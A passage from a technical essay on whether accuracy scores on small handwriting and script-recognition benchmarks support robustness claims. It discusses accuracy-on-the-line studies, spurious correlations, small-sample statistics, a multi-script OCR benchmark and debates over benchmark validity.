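The first 20% of this ranking contained 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture, compared with about 20% for a random selection. Ranking the pictures only by the classifier's confidence on the clean versions found 58% and 36%, so most of the benefit was available without artificial damage. The damaged images added nine percentage points in each case, but more than half of the print failures were still outside the first 20%.

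This suggests that a group with a small character set could use artificial damage to decide which characters to print, photograph and test first when it doesn't have the resources to recapture them all. Tests on new prints would still leave out old ink and damaged paper.

None of these studies used handwriting. The Hindi collection DohaScript could be used for a first test on handwriting, because Singh and colleagues already divided its pages, which all contain the same text, into clean and poor-quality groups. Researchers could train several recognisers on part of the clean group, damage the remaining clean pages with software, and compare how the recognisers rank on those pages with how they rank on the naturally poor ones. Different people wrote the two groups, so differences in handwriting could explain part of any disagreement between the rankings.

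## Whether scores on one dataset predict scores on other data and scripts

A group without a second collection can still defend its benchmark by arguing that models that do well on one dataset tend to do well on others. If this tendency is strong enough, an ordinary test score is indirect evidence about new collections (claim 4) and perhaps about other scripts (claim 5). Researchers have tested for this tendency in thousands of models, most of them trained on photographs.

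### Accuracy on the line

On one of the new ImageNet test sets that Recht and colleagues built, none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place in the ranking. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues investigated how widely this pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large networks, and tested each one on held-out images from the same source as its training data and on images from a different source. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model, the points lay close to a line for most pairs of datasets.

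The line is straighter on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. This scale replaces an accuracy with the matching position on a normal curve, written Φ⁻¹, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(A_shift) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(A_home) + b

where A_home is the accuracy on the familiar source and A_shift the accuracy on the other one. On this scale, the step from 99% to 99.9% is as large as the step from 50% to 78%. If nearly every model for a script scores above 99%, the accuracy that such a line predicts elsewhere depends on a handful of errors.

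The table gives some of Miller and colleagues' results. R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
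| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lost accuracy on the shifted test, but by a predictable amount. Training for longer or on more images from the same source changed accuracy on both tests together, but did not raise shifted accuracy above the level predicted by the original score.

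Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Suppose there are two classes, whose images scatter around the points μ and −μ with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|)). Now let the new source multiply the distance between the classes by α and the spread by γ, and also move the class centres by an amount β in a random direction Δ. Substituting these changes gives

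Φ⁻¹(A_shift) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(A_home) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ|θ|)

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it is usually small, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is usually nearly orthogonal to any given weight vector. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 1/28 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

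This argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. If the new source changes a feature that some models rely on, the second term can be large and vary greatly between models.

### Effective robustness

Because good models tend to do better everywhere, a high score on shifted data doesn't show that a training method does anything special for robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model with the line:

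effective robustness = A_shift − f(A_home)

Here f(A_home) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with that home score.

Suppose a laboratory tests many ordinary models on a home dataset and a second collection. Models that score 90% at home typically score 70% on the second collection, and those that score 97% typically score 84%. Model A scores 97% at home and 84% on the second collection, while model B scores 90% and 74%. A loses 13 points and B loses 16, so A looks more robust by that measure alone. But A does only as well as its home score predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. B scores four points above its prediction, which gives it an effective robustness of four points. A is still the better choice for reading the second collection, but a researcher looking for ways to make models more robust should study B's training.

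The line has to come from models trained only on the home data. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training lay on a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both tests. Further training on CIFAR-10 moved them onto the ordinary line, but on wildlife photographs, pretrained networks stayed on a separate line even after further training. Most networks for small script datasets start from ImageNet weights, so a line fitted to networks trained from scratch could be the wrong baseline for them.

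Two models with the same home score have the same predicted score. The two Devanagari models tied at home, so the difference in their effective robustness on each new collection is the difference in their scores on it. But two models aren't enough to determine whether either is above the line.

### Rankings on a deliberately different dataset

Miller and colleagues tested trained models on new data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether network designs keep the same ranking when trained from scratch on other data, which is closer to claim 5. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but with little else in common. They chose classes that ImageNet doesn't contain, selected images from the web by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and didn't have anyone check the labels. A network could identify which of the two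 datasets an image came from with 97% accuracy.

They then trained nine designs from scratch, from AlexNet to recent networks such as ConvNeXt. They gave every design the same tuning budget and fixed the rules in advance, because someone who knows the expected ranking might otherwise keep tuning the models until it appears. The nine designs score between 57% and 85% on ImageNet and scored between roughly 40% and 60% on ImageNot, in the same order. The correlation between the two sets of scores, each divided by AlexNet's, was 0.99. A random order of nine designs would match with probability one in 362,880.

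This is good evidence that a benchmark can identify better designs even if its images and labels are unlike those of later applications, but it is weaker evidence for a small script benchmark. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that ImageNet's scale and diversity may be what matters, and a set of 4,000 characters on one kind of form has neither. They also cite Kornblith and colleagues, who found that rankings did not replicate cleanly on smaller and older datasets, although the correlation with ImageNet was still strong. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the nine designs from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped.

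The result also concerns rankings rather than accuracy. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that a good benchmark should mainly provide reliable rankings, because accuracy changes so much between datasets. That is a sensible aim for research on network designs, but a robustness claim is about how much accuracy a model keeps. Two designs can stay in the same order even if both lose half their accuracy.

### Shifts without a line

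Miller and colleagues also report cases where home accuracy poorly predicted accuracy on shifted data. In one, Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% home accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

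One possible cause is that many tissue images come from the same slide and resemble one another. To explore this, Miller and colleagues made several altered copies of each of a small number of CIFAR-10 images. Using these near-copies as the test set made accuracy under distribution shift vary much more, and had a larger effect than using them as the training set. A script test set with 40 characters from each of four writers has a similar structure, so its scores under distribution shift could scatter widely even if there is an underlying linear trend.

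Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 was another exception, with an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues made neighbouring pixels in the noise vary together as they do in the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. This fits their theory, in which a shift that changes the pattern of variation can break the linear relationship. Two kinds of noise can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether home accuracy predicts accuracy on noisy images.

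Wrong labels may have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data and features irrelevant to the class can together cause models that score higher on the original dataset to score lower on other data. Their proof concerns linear classifiers. Small script datasets often have both noise and irrelevant features, since few experts are available to check the labels and the images contain a lot of irrelevant detail, such as paper texture.

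### When a line means that the test was too easy

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a strong linear relationship between home and shifted scores can be a sign of a flaw in the shifted test rather than a reason to rely on home scores. Many such tests exist to find out whether models rely on spurious correlations, which are cues that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Using such a cue raises the home score and should lower the shifted one. If shifted scores rise with home scores throughout, the shifted test may not have changed the cue enough to expose models that use it.

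An invented example shows how this works. Suppose volunteers wrote one of two similar letters mostly on cream paper and the other mostly on white, so that paper colour alone gives the right answer for 98% of the home images. A model that looks only at the strokes is right 90% of the time. Let w be the share of images for which a model goes by the paper, and let the second collection swap the two colours:

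A_home = 0.90(1 − w) + 0.98w

A_shift = 0.90(1 − w) + 0.02w

When w is zero, the model scores 90% on both collections. When w is one half, it scores 94% on the home collection and 46% on the second. Among models that differ only in w, a higher home score therefore means a lower score on the second collection. But if the second collection happens to use the same paper for the same letters, each model scores the same on both. A plot of one score against the other is then a perfect line, and it doesn't show that some of the models rely on the paper.

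*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states the general requirement that the misleading correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the shifted data. Colored MNIST was built to meet this requirement. Its makers coloured the digits red or green so that colour and label were strongly correlated, then flipped the correlation between training and test data (*OoD Bench*, 2022). Naturally collected datasets rarely meet the requirement. Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading benchmarks and found that in most of them, scores on the original and shifted data are still positively correlated. They recommend looking for events that change conditions abruptly, such as a pandemic.

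Whether a test can fairly be called "misspecified" depends on its purpose. For an archive that wants to know which model will read its registers best, a strong linear relationship between benchmark scores and scores on the registers is useful even if the registers don't reverse every misleading cue. The criticism applies to anyone who takes that relationship as evidence that models don't use such cues.

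Accuracy on a model's home dataset can also correlate positively with accuracy on a whole shifted test set but negatively with accuracy on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each one classified correctly. They then used a program to search for a subset of images on which models with better home scores did worse. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between home and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. For wildlife photographs from a new location, it was 0.89 over all 6,122 images and −0.77 over a subset of 1,000. For a set of sketches, by contrast, the program could reach a correlation of −0.3 only with subsets of up to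 about 6% of the images.

A program that searches for negative correlations will tend to find some. As a check, Salaudeen and colleagues used separate models for the search and for the final correlation. The correlation stayed strongly positive in randomly chosen subsets and was near zero in subsets of the hardest images. But the final correlation still came from images the program had selected, so it doesn't show how common such images would be in a fresh sample. The selected X-rays were also only moderately unusual, with 68% labelled for one group of lung-lining conditions, compared with 61% of all the images. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues describe the positive line as "often" an artefact of pooling different images. In the published abstract, they say only that it "can be" one, and this weaker wording fits the evidence better.

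A script benchmark could pool images of different characters, from different writers or on different kinds of paper. Finding a group of images on which models with higher overall scores do worse would require testing many models on many images from each group.

### A handful of models on one script

The range of results makes it risky to assume a line for a new script, and a small benchmark can't establish one. The reason is partly the number of models. A correlation r between two sets of scores has a confidence interval, which statisticians usually calculate after the transformation

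z = ½ · ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With k models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(k − 3). The table shows the result if the measured correlation is 0.90.

| Models tested | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

With four models, even a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a negative relation. Salaudeen and colleagues set a much stricter standard, adding models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 1,010 models on one dataset and 610 on another. Fewer models can be enough when they differ widely and the relation is very close, as with the nine designs in ImageNot.

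Models for one script usually have scores that are closer together. The nine networks tested on damaged Tamil characters scored between 95.7% and 97.8% on clean images. Calculated from the published accuracies, the correlation between their clean scores and their scores under moderately strong Gaussian noise is about −0.12. The rough interval, from −0.73 to 0.59, includes fairly strong relations in either direction.

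A small test set makes matters worse because errors in measuring the home scores weaken any correlation. If the models' true home accuracies have variance V and each measured accuracy has standard error SE, then

r_measured ≈ r_true · √[V / (V + SE²)]

Suppose the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of one percentage point. On the invented benchmark of 160 images, the standard error is 1.7 points, so even if true accuracies on the two collections were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation would be only about 0.5. This estimate assumes that the models' errors are independent. Because the models all read the same images, they share some sampling error, which would make the drop in correlation smaller, but measurement error on the second collection would lower the correlation further.

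Fitting a line also requires a second collection. A group that has one can test its model on it directly, which is better evidence about that collection than a prediction. A group without one needs a line fitted to other data. A line fitted to many models on two Devanagari collections might be a reasonable guide to scores on a third. Using a line fitted to photographs requires assuming that new writers and scanners affect scores on characters much as a new source affects scores on photographs.

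### Fourteen systems on 158 scripts

Some recognition systems can in principle output text in any script, so researchers can test directly whether good results on one script carry over to others. Kargaran and colleagues did this in April 2026 with GlotOCR Bench, which covers 158 scripts and contains 16,375 texts, mostly sentences. It has 4,000 texts for Latin, 400 for each of a few other scripts and at most 100 for each of the rest. They found fewer than 100 texts for 68 of the scripts.

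A program rendered each text in a digital font, once on a plain white background and once as an imitation of an aged document, with textured paper, worn ink and compression marks. The systems received only the image and an instruction to transcribe it. Kargaran and colleagues count a transcription as nearly perfect if its character error rate is at most 5%. They score leniently, ignoring spaces and using the best of four versions of each answer, including the answer read backwards and the answer without accents and similar marks.

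They sorted the scripts into three tiers by how common they are on the web. The first tier is Latin, the second has nine scripts, including Arabic, Devanagari and Thai, and the third has the other 148, including Burmese, Ethiopic and Khmer. The table gives the percentage of nearly perfect transcriptions in each tier and, in the last column, the percentage of answers in a recognisable but wrong script, averaged over scripts.

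| System | Latin | Nine common scripts | 148 other scripts | Wrong script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3 | 82.7 | 7.7 | 70.2 |
| dots.mocr | 93.1 | 78.1 | 7.7 | 50.2 |
| dots.ocr | 91.8 | 78.3 | 7.7 | 38.3 |
| HunyuanOCR | 85.3 | 73.9 | 3.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5 | 67.1 | 0.8 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 1.6 | 72.1 |
| olmOCR-2 | 90.5 | 63.8 | 0.3 | 81.7 |
| RolmOCR | 89.6 | 61.8 | 0.2 | 78.9 |
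| LightOnOCR-2 | 89.8 | 51.6 | 0.7 | 79.2 |
| Nanonets-OCR2 | 88.6 | 51.1 | 0.2 | 78.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 79.8 | 48.6 | 2.0 | 69.7 |
| FireRed-OCR | 83.6 | 46.5 | 0.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2 | 39.7 | 0.3 | 63.7 |
| GLM-OCR | 89.5 | 29.8 | 0.0 | 74.2 |

A good Latin score does not guarantee a good score on other scripts. Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-OCR both reach 89.5% on Latin, but on the nine common scripts one reaches 67.1% and the other 29.8%. Across the 14 systems, Latin scores correlate with scores on the nine common scripts at 0.56, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.84. The correlation with scores on the 148 other scripts is 0.50, but it falls to −0.29 without the first three systems in the table, and the remaining 11 systems are too few to distinguish that from zero.

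The systems seldom signal that they can't read a script. On average, 68% of their answers were in the wrong script, 13% were meaningless output such as repeated digits, and only 6% were blank. dots.ocr left the most answers blank, at 42%. The wrong script is often related to the right one. Grantha tended to come out as Tamil and Coptic as Greek, so a librarian who doesn't know the script could easily mistake the result for a transcription.

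To test whether recognising the script was the main difficulty, Kargaran and colleagues told GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image. The hint made no difference for 125 of 149 scripts, improved results for 21 and made them worse for three. They conclude that the system can't read the characters and had too little exposure to them in training. This is plausible, but they infer exposure from how common a script is on the web rather than from the systems' training data. Some failures may also come from the benchmark itself. For example, the program rendered Mongolian and Old Uyghur horizontally, although both are traditionally written vertically.

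The six systems that Kargaran and colleagues compared on imitations of aged documents scored lower on them than on clean ones. On Latin, GPT-4.1 lost 13.8% of its clean score and olmOCR-2 lost 19.7%. On the 148 other scripts, the losses in percentage points were small because the clean scores were already close to zero. A system that can't read a script at all loses no accuracy on a damaged page, so a small loss indicates robustness only if the clean score is reasonably high.

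### What a hundred rendered sentences can settle

A hundred sentences are enough to show that a system can't read a script. If none of its transcriptions is close to perfect, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 3%. With 20 sentences, the limit is 14%, which still rules out a usable system.

The same sentences can't rank two weak systems on one script. If one system transcribes four of 100 sentences correctly and the other none, their results differ on only four sentences. A two-sided exact McNemar test can't find a significant difference at the 5% level with fewer than six such sentences, even if all of them favour the same system. The averages over 148 scripts are more stable because they rest on many more sentences, but they don't show how well a system does on any particular script. A system would average about 7.7% if it transcribed every sentence correctly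 in 11 of the 148 scripts and almost none in the others. Three systems share this average, and each could owe it to different scripts. Someone who wants to digitise Khmer should therefore look up the results for Khmer.

The shortage of fonts also limits what the results show. The program could draw on 1,907 font families for Latin, but the median for the 148 other scripts was one. In a script with only one font, every sentence has the same letter shapes, as if a handwriting dataset had a single writer. A high score would show that a system can read that font, but not that it can read handwriting, where shapes vary, strokes break and letters touch. A failure is more informative, because a system that can't read a script in clean print is unlikely to read it in handwriting.

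The low scores are also weak evidence about networks trained for a single script. Burmese is among the 148 scripts, yet a small network trained on Burmese digits reads 99.83% of its test images correctly. Ten isolated digits are much easier to read than whole sentences, but the network was also trained on thousands of examples of the script, whereas the low scores measure how systems perform without such training. If anything, GlotOCR Bench strengthens the case for collecting small datasets.

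All the figures are for the 14 systems in the table. Kargaran and colleagues write in their abstract that even the strongest frontier models fail to generalise beyond 30 scripts, but the two commercial systems they tested were a lightweight model and one from 2025. Their results therefore don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can read. They maintain an online ranking and plan to add other systems to it.

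A comparable test on handwriting would need several collections that differ in known ways. *ATHAAR* provides these for Arabic, with 3,893 lines from 24 manuscripts. Researchers can test a model on the same chapter in 13 copies, on other chapters from eight of the same manuscripts, and on nine other treatises. Testing a large and varied set of models on all three parts would show whether accuracy on familiar pages predicts accuracy on a new scribe, a new chapter or a new work. The findings would apply to medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, and other scripts would need their own collections.

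## What has to be true for an accuracy figure to support a robustness claim

The experiments described so far measure how much accuracy changes when the data change, but they don't show how to judge a new paper that reports 95% accuracy on one small test set and calls its model robust. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with intelligence and personality tests, and researchers who study benchmarks have borrowed the concept of validity from psychology.

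### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Suppose volunteers write each character of a script in its own row of a form, next to a small printed row number. The cropping program leaves a sliver of the number at the edge of every image, so a network can score 95% by learning the numbers. That figure correctly counts the network's right answers, and it would probably recur with new writers using the same form, but it doesn't measure how well the network reads handwriting. The Hebrew script classifier had this kind of problem, since it often gave the right answer for patches that contained no writing.

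External validity is the degree to which a result holds for data, people and settings outside the study. A test can measure the right property for one group of writers but not for another. For example, a network that relies only on the strokes might score 95% on students' handwriting but 80% on registers kept by clerks who learned older forms of several letters.

The two kinds of validity can fail together. The first network would lose its cue on a form without row numbers, and its accuracy would fall sharply. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments on the effects of AI tools, warns that a measure with good construct validity in one condition may not measure the same thing in another. A builder who has checked that a network reads strokes on clean scans therefore has to check again on phone photographs.

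### From 95% to "robust" in seven premises

Take the invented benchmark with 160 test characters by four writers. Someone who goes from "95% on this test set" to "robust to distribution shift" relies on these premises:

1. The labels are correct. Several readers of the script can check this by labelling the test images independently, without seeing the existing labels.
2. The test images did not influence the model. The evidence would be a list of writers showing that nobody appears on both sides of the split, a search for duplicate images, and a record of how often the group looked at the test score.
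3. The true accuracy for people like the test writers is close to 95%. This requires a confidence interval that treats writers, rather than images, as the independent units.
4. The model reached 95% by reading the characters. If so, its accuracy should fall to chance when a program removes the ink, and should barely change when the program replaces the background.
5. The claim names a shift, such as from scanners to phone cameras, and the largest loss of accuracy that still counts as robust. The group has to supply this definition itself, because no experiment can.
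6. On legible images with that shift, the model loses no more than the stated amount. Only a test on such images can show this.
7. The shifted images represent all the cases that the claim covers. A claim about phone cameras in general needs photographs from several phones, people and rooms.

If all seven premises hold, the model is robust to the stated shift. The original test provides no evidence about premises 6 and 7, because none of its 160 images contains the shift. It only provides the baseline for the comparison.

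Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise treat robustness as a score that stays stable enough when something specific changes. Write δ for the largest acceptable loss. The claim is then

A_home − A_shift ≤ δ

where A_home is the accuracy on the familiar source and A_shift the accuracy on the shifted images. Suppose δ is five points, the measured loss is three, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from −3 to 9 points. The loss isn't statistically significant, because the interval includes zero, but the data are still compatible with a loss of nine points. To support the claim, the whole interval should lie below five. Small tests often produce losses that are "not significant" simply because their intervals are so wide.

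Moderate doubts about several premises add up. If a reader gives each of the six factual premises a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, compared such an argument to a bridge that fails if a single span gives way. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow this comparison and advise researchers to work on the weakest span. For most of the script datasets described earlier, the weakest span is premise 6, because their builders collected no shifted images.

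### Five inferences and their conditions

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score rather than of the dataset. The same dataset can therefore support one conclusion but not another. Their procedure has four steps: state the intended conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow from the score, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Researchers may have to go through the steps several times.

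They distinguish five inferences. The table applies their conditions to the Burmese digit set, on which the best network reached 99.83%.

| Inference from the score | Conditions | Burmese digits |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation, to new data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough | The test writers are absent from training, but only about 30 people wrote the 27,561 images |
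| Extrapolation, to other benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and the score is informative about other measures | There is no result from a second collection, and overall accuracy reveals little about nines, which make up 1.4% of the test |
| Conceptualisation, to the task in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data represent the classes, and the measure reflects success | The digits are isolated and clean, so the test omits finding and separating them on a page |
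| Predictability, to the best performance any model could reach | The models are diverse, the data are sufficient, and the images contain the relevant information | Aung and colleagues tried three networks, and shrinking images to 28 by 28 pixels may have closed the gap that marks a one |
| Decision, to a course of action | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups, and has no harmful side effects | An office would need to know what a misread digit costs and whether accuracy differs by age or region |

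The condition about measures is easy to overlook. A clerk who enters phone numbers needs every digit to be right. If errors were independent, the network would read 98.3% of ten-digit numbers correctly at 99.83% accuracy per digit, but only 60% at 95% accuracy per digit. A benchmark that scores single digits can therefore make a model look much closer to practical use than it is.

Freiesleben and Zezulka present their conditions as sufficient but not strictly necessary, so a modest conclusion may need less. For example, checking whether the Burmese network does far better than guessing doesn't require hundreds of writers.

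They also apply the procedure to ImageNet. In the ImageNet competition, a model's answer counts as correct if the official label is among its five guesses. They cite an estimate that about 20% of the images have more than one plausible label. A model can therefore be marked correct with four absurd guesses and the official label, or marked wrong with five sensible guesses that don't include it. Because of this and the large drops in accuracy on rebuilt test sets, they reject the inference from ImageNet error rates to error rates on image classification in general, but accept a narrower inference about how the models rank.

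### What reviews of published benchmarks have found

Benchmark builders seldom provide the evidence that these premises require. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models. A keyword search of the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, found 2,189 candidates. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts decided which to include.

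One expert answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering the property it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims based on it. Second readers checked 46 randomly chosen articles. Agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the individual percentages are less exact than their decimal places suggest.

In the results, 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling (taking items because they are readily available), and another 27.0% used it in part. Together that is 39.3%, but the paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0%. Of the articles, 53.4% gave some evidence or argument for construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

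The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes articles whose only justification was an argument that their tasks resemble real ones. But a benchmark without a published justification may still be valid.

All of these benchmarks test language models, so the percentages can't be applied to handwriting datasets. The nearest counterpart in vision is *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), which examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference, 126 on classifying images and 221 on outlining structures within them. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the others tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

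Half of the classification papers with a separate test set had 500 or fewer test images. The median improvement in accuracy was one percentage point. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that supporting such a difference takes at least eight times as many images, or about 4,000. For 86% of the classification papers, they estimate a more than 5% probability that the winning method was not really better, though any of these methods may still be better. The calculation depends on how often two models are right about the same images, which they had to estimate from other data, but plausible alternative values led to similar conclusions.

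*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) is an older review that covers a wider range of vision research. It covers 200 conference papers, half on language and half on computer vision. The vision papers dated from 2019 to 2021, and 25 of the 100 were on medical imaging. Most papers in both fields reported single figures without error bars. Test data often came from the same source as the training data in both fields, and this appeared to be even more common in vision, so many of these papers contained no evidence for premise 6.

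Dataset builders also make broad claims before anyone trains a model. In *Position*, Zhao (2024) studied the use of the word "diversity" in 135 image and text datasets, and argues that builders should define the term and then check that the data fit the definition. The eight students behind the Sanskrit set might count as diverse in slant and stroke width, but hardly in age or schooling. With a written definition, a builder would know which of these traits to measure.

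Neither of the two vision reviews is about handwriting. The lack of intervals among the eight script datasets compared earlier fits the same pattern, but eight hand-picked datasets can't show how common the problem is.

### The critics' case

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold an arbitrary selection of things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads to the outside world. They argue that ImageNet came to stand for visual recognition in general, though it is just as selective. In one analysis they cite, 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India.

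More images wouldn't solve the problem Raji and colleagues describe. Every dataset reflects choices about what to include and how to label it, so no finite collection can represent vision in general. A score on ImageNet is evidence about ImageNet's classes, sources and labels. Raji and colleagues also point to marketing. In 2021, Microsoft presented its score on a language benchmark as a milestone "toward general AI".

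Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, put more weight on incentives. A record score brings citations, downloads and public trust, and the largest laboratories are best placed to achieve one. Journalists and buyers then repeat the score without stating the conditions under which researchers obtained it. Branford and Kraft argue that this disadvantages smaller laboratories and marginalised groups of users even if nobody acts in bad faith.

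The same thing could happen to a script benchmark. A company might take the 95% accuracy that a university group measured on forms filled in by students, and offer a ministry "95% accurate handwriting recognition". The group's paper would carefully describe who the writers were, but the ministry would never read it.

Scores can also matter to regulators. Branford and Kraft point out that the EU's AI Act requires benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety. It mentions the Act and NIST guidance as reasons to produce evidence that others can interpret, and recommends separate reports on capability, behaviour and governance instead of a single safety score. Both papers are mainly about language models, so they don't establish what a regulator would require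 of a character recogniser.

Branford and Kraft go beyond their evidence when they cite the review by Bean and colleagues to call many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues showed that many articles contain no justification, but they did not test whether the scores predict anything. Branford and Kraft's argument about prestige is also aimed mainly at famous benchmarks, whereas a dataset of Grantha characters gives its builders little power.

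### The case for narrow benchmarks

The defence of narrow benchmarks begins with Salaudeen and Hardt's point that a benchmark that reliably ranks network designs can guide research even if a 95% accuracy on it does not predict accuracy on other data.

Rankings from smaller tests can be much less stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a competition in which 160 models predicted outcomes for teenagers from a survey of about 4,200 families. When researchers resampled the test data, the top-ranked model for predicting school grades changed in more than half the cases. Rankings can also be wrong because of the evaluation method. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) shows that common methods, including some uses of cross-validation, can be likely to rank the worse of two models higher even when their performance differs greatly.

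Refuting a universal claim takes much less data than supporting one, as the example of the fifth writer showed. A few dozen clear Burmese digits that a system misreads are enough to disprove a claim that it reads any handwriting, provided that the labels are correct and the tester didn't cause the failure. The same digits can't refute a claim that the system reads most handwriting.

Narrow claims can also be useful in themselves. A clinic whose forms have one box per digit would benefit from a network that reads isolated Burmese digits written by people whose handwriting it hasn't seen, even if the network couldn't read Tamil.

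The last argument is that strict standards can do harm. If journals accepted only datasets with hundreds of writers and a second collection, the Sahidic Coptic set would not qualify, since one scribe wrote the whole manuscript. Researchers would fall back on private data, as some already have for Devanagari. Small groups and small language communities would suffer most, and they are among those whom Branford and Kraft want to protect. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy their whole checklist, but they ask builders to explain the items they skip.

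### Where the two sides disagree

Critics and defenders of benchmarks agree more than their language suggests. Raji and colleagues endorse benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and reading isolated digits in one script is such a task. Defenders of benchmark rankings don't claim that a 95% score will hold for other data.

The dispute arises partly because people are asking different questions. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish evaluations of a learning method from evaluations of an application. A ranking may show a researcher whether one design learns better than another, but someone who wants to install a recogniser in an archive needs to know how many characters it will misread there. Robustness claims usually matter to people installing a system, so the argument from rankings doesn't help to justify them.

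Freiesleben and Zezulka disagree with Branford and Kraft about what happens when a score is used outside the paper that reports it. Freiesleben and Zezulka think whoever draws an inference has to justify it, although they also want benchmark builders to explain their design choices to users. Branford and Kraft think a benchmark's flaws can't be separated from how people use its scores, which implies that careful wording by the builder isn't enough. One could investigate this by following scores from papers into brochures and official documents, and counting how often the description of the writers and the split is kept.

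Critics can reasonably demand that the builder of a small script dataset limit the claim clearly, because doing so takes only a few sentences. Demanding more writers or a second collection is reasonable only if the builder wants to make a claim that depends on the additional data.

### How a builder with few writers can word a claim

Binette and Reiter recommend deciding what quantity an evaluation should estimate before reporting a score. For handwriting, the average over images and the average over writers can differ. Suppose a network correctly reads 99% of the 400 characters contributed by one test writer and 90% of the 40 contributed by each of nine others. Its accuracy over all images is 94.7%, but its average over writers is 90.9%. Someone who wants to know how well the network will read a new person's handwriting needs the second figure.

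An interval by writer can be calculated from the same list of personal accuracies. With k writers, average accuracy ā and standard deviation s between their accuracies, it is

ā ± t · s/√k

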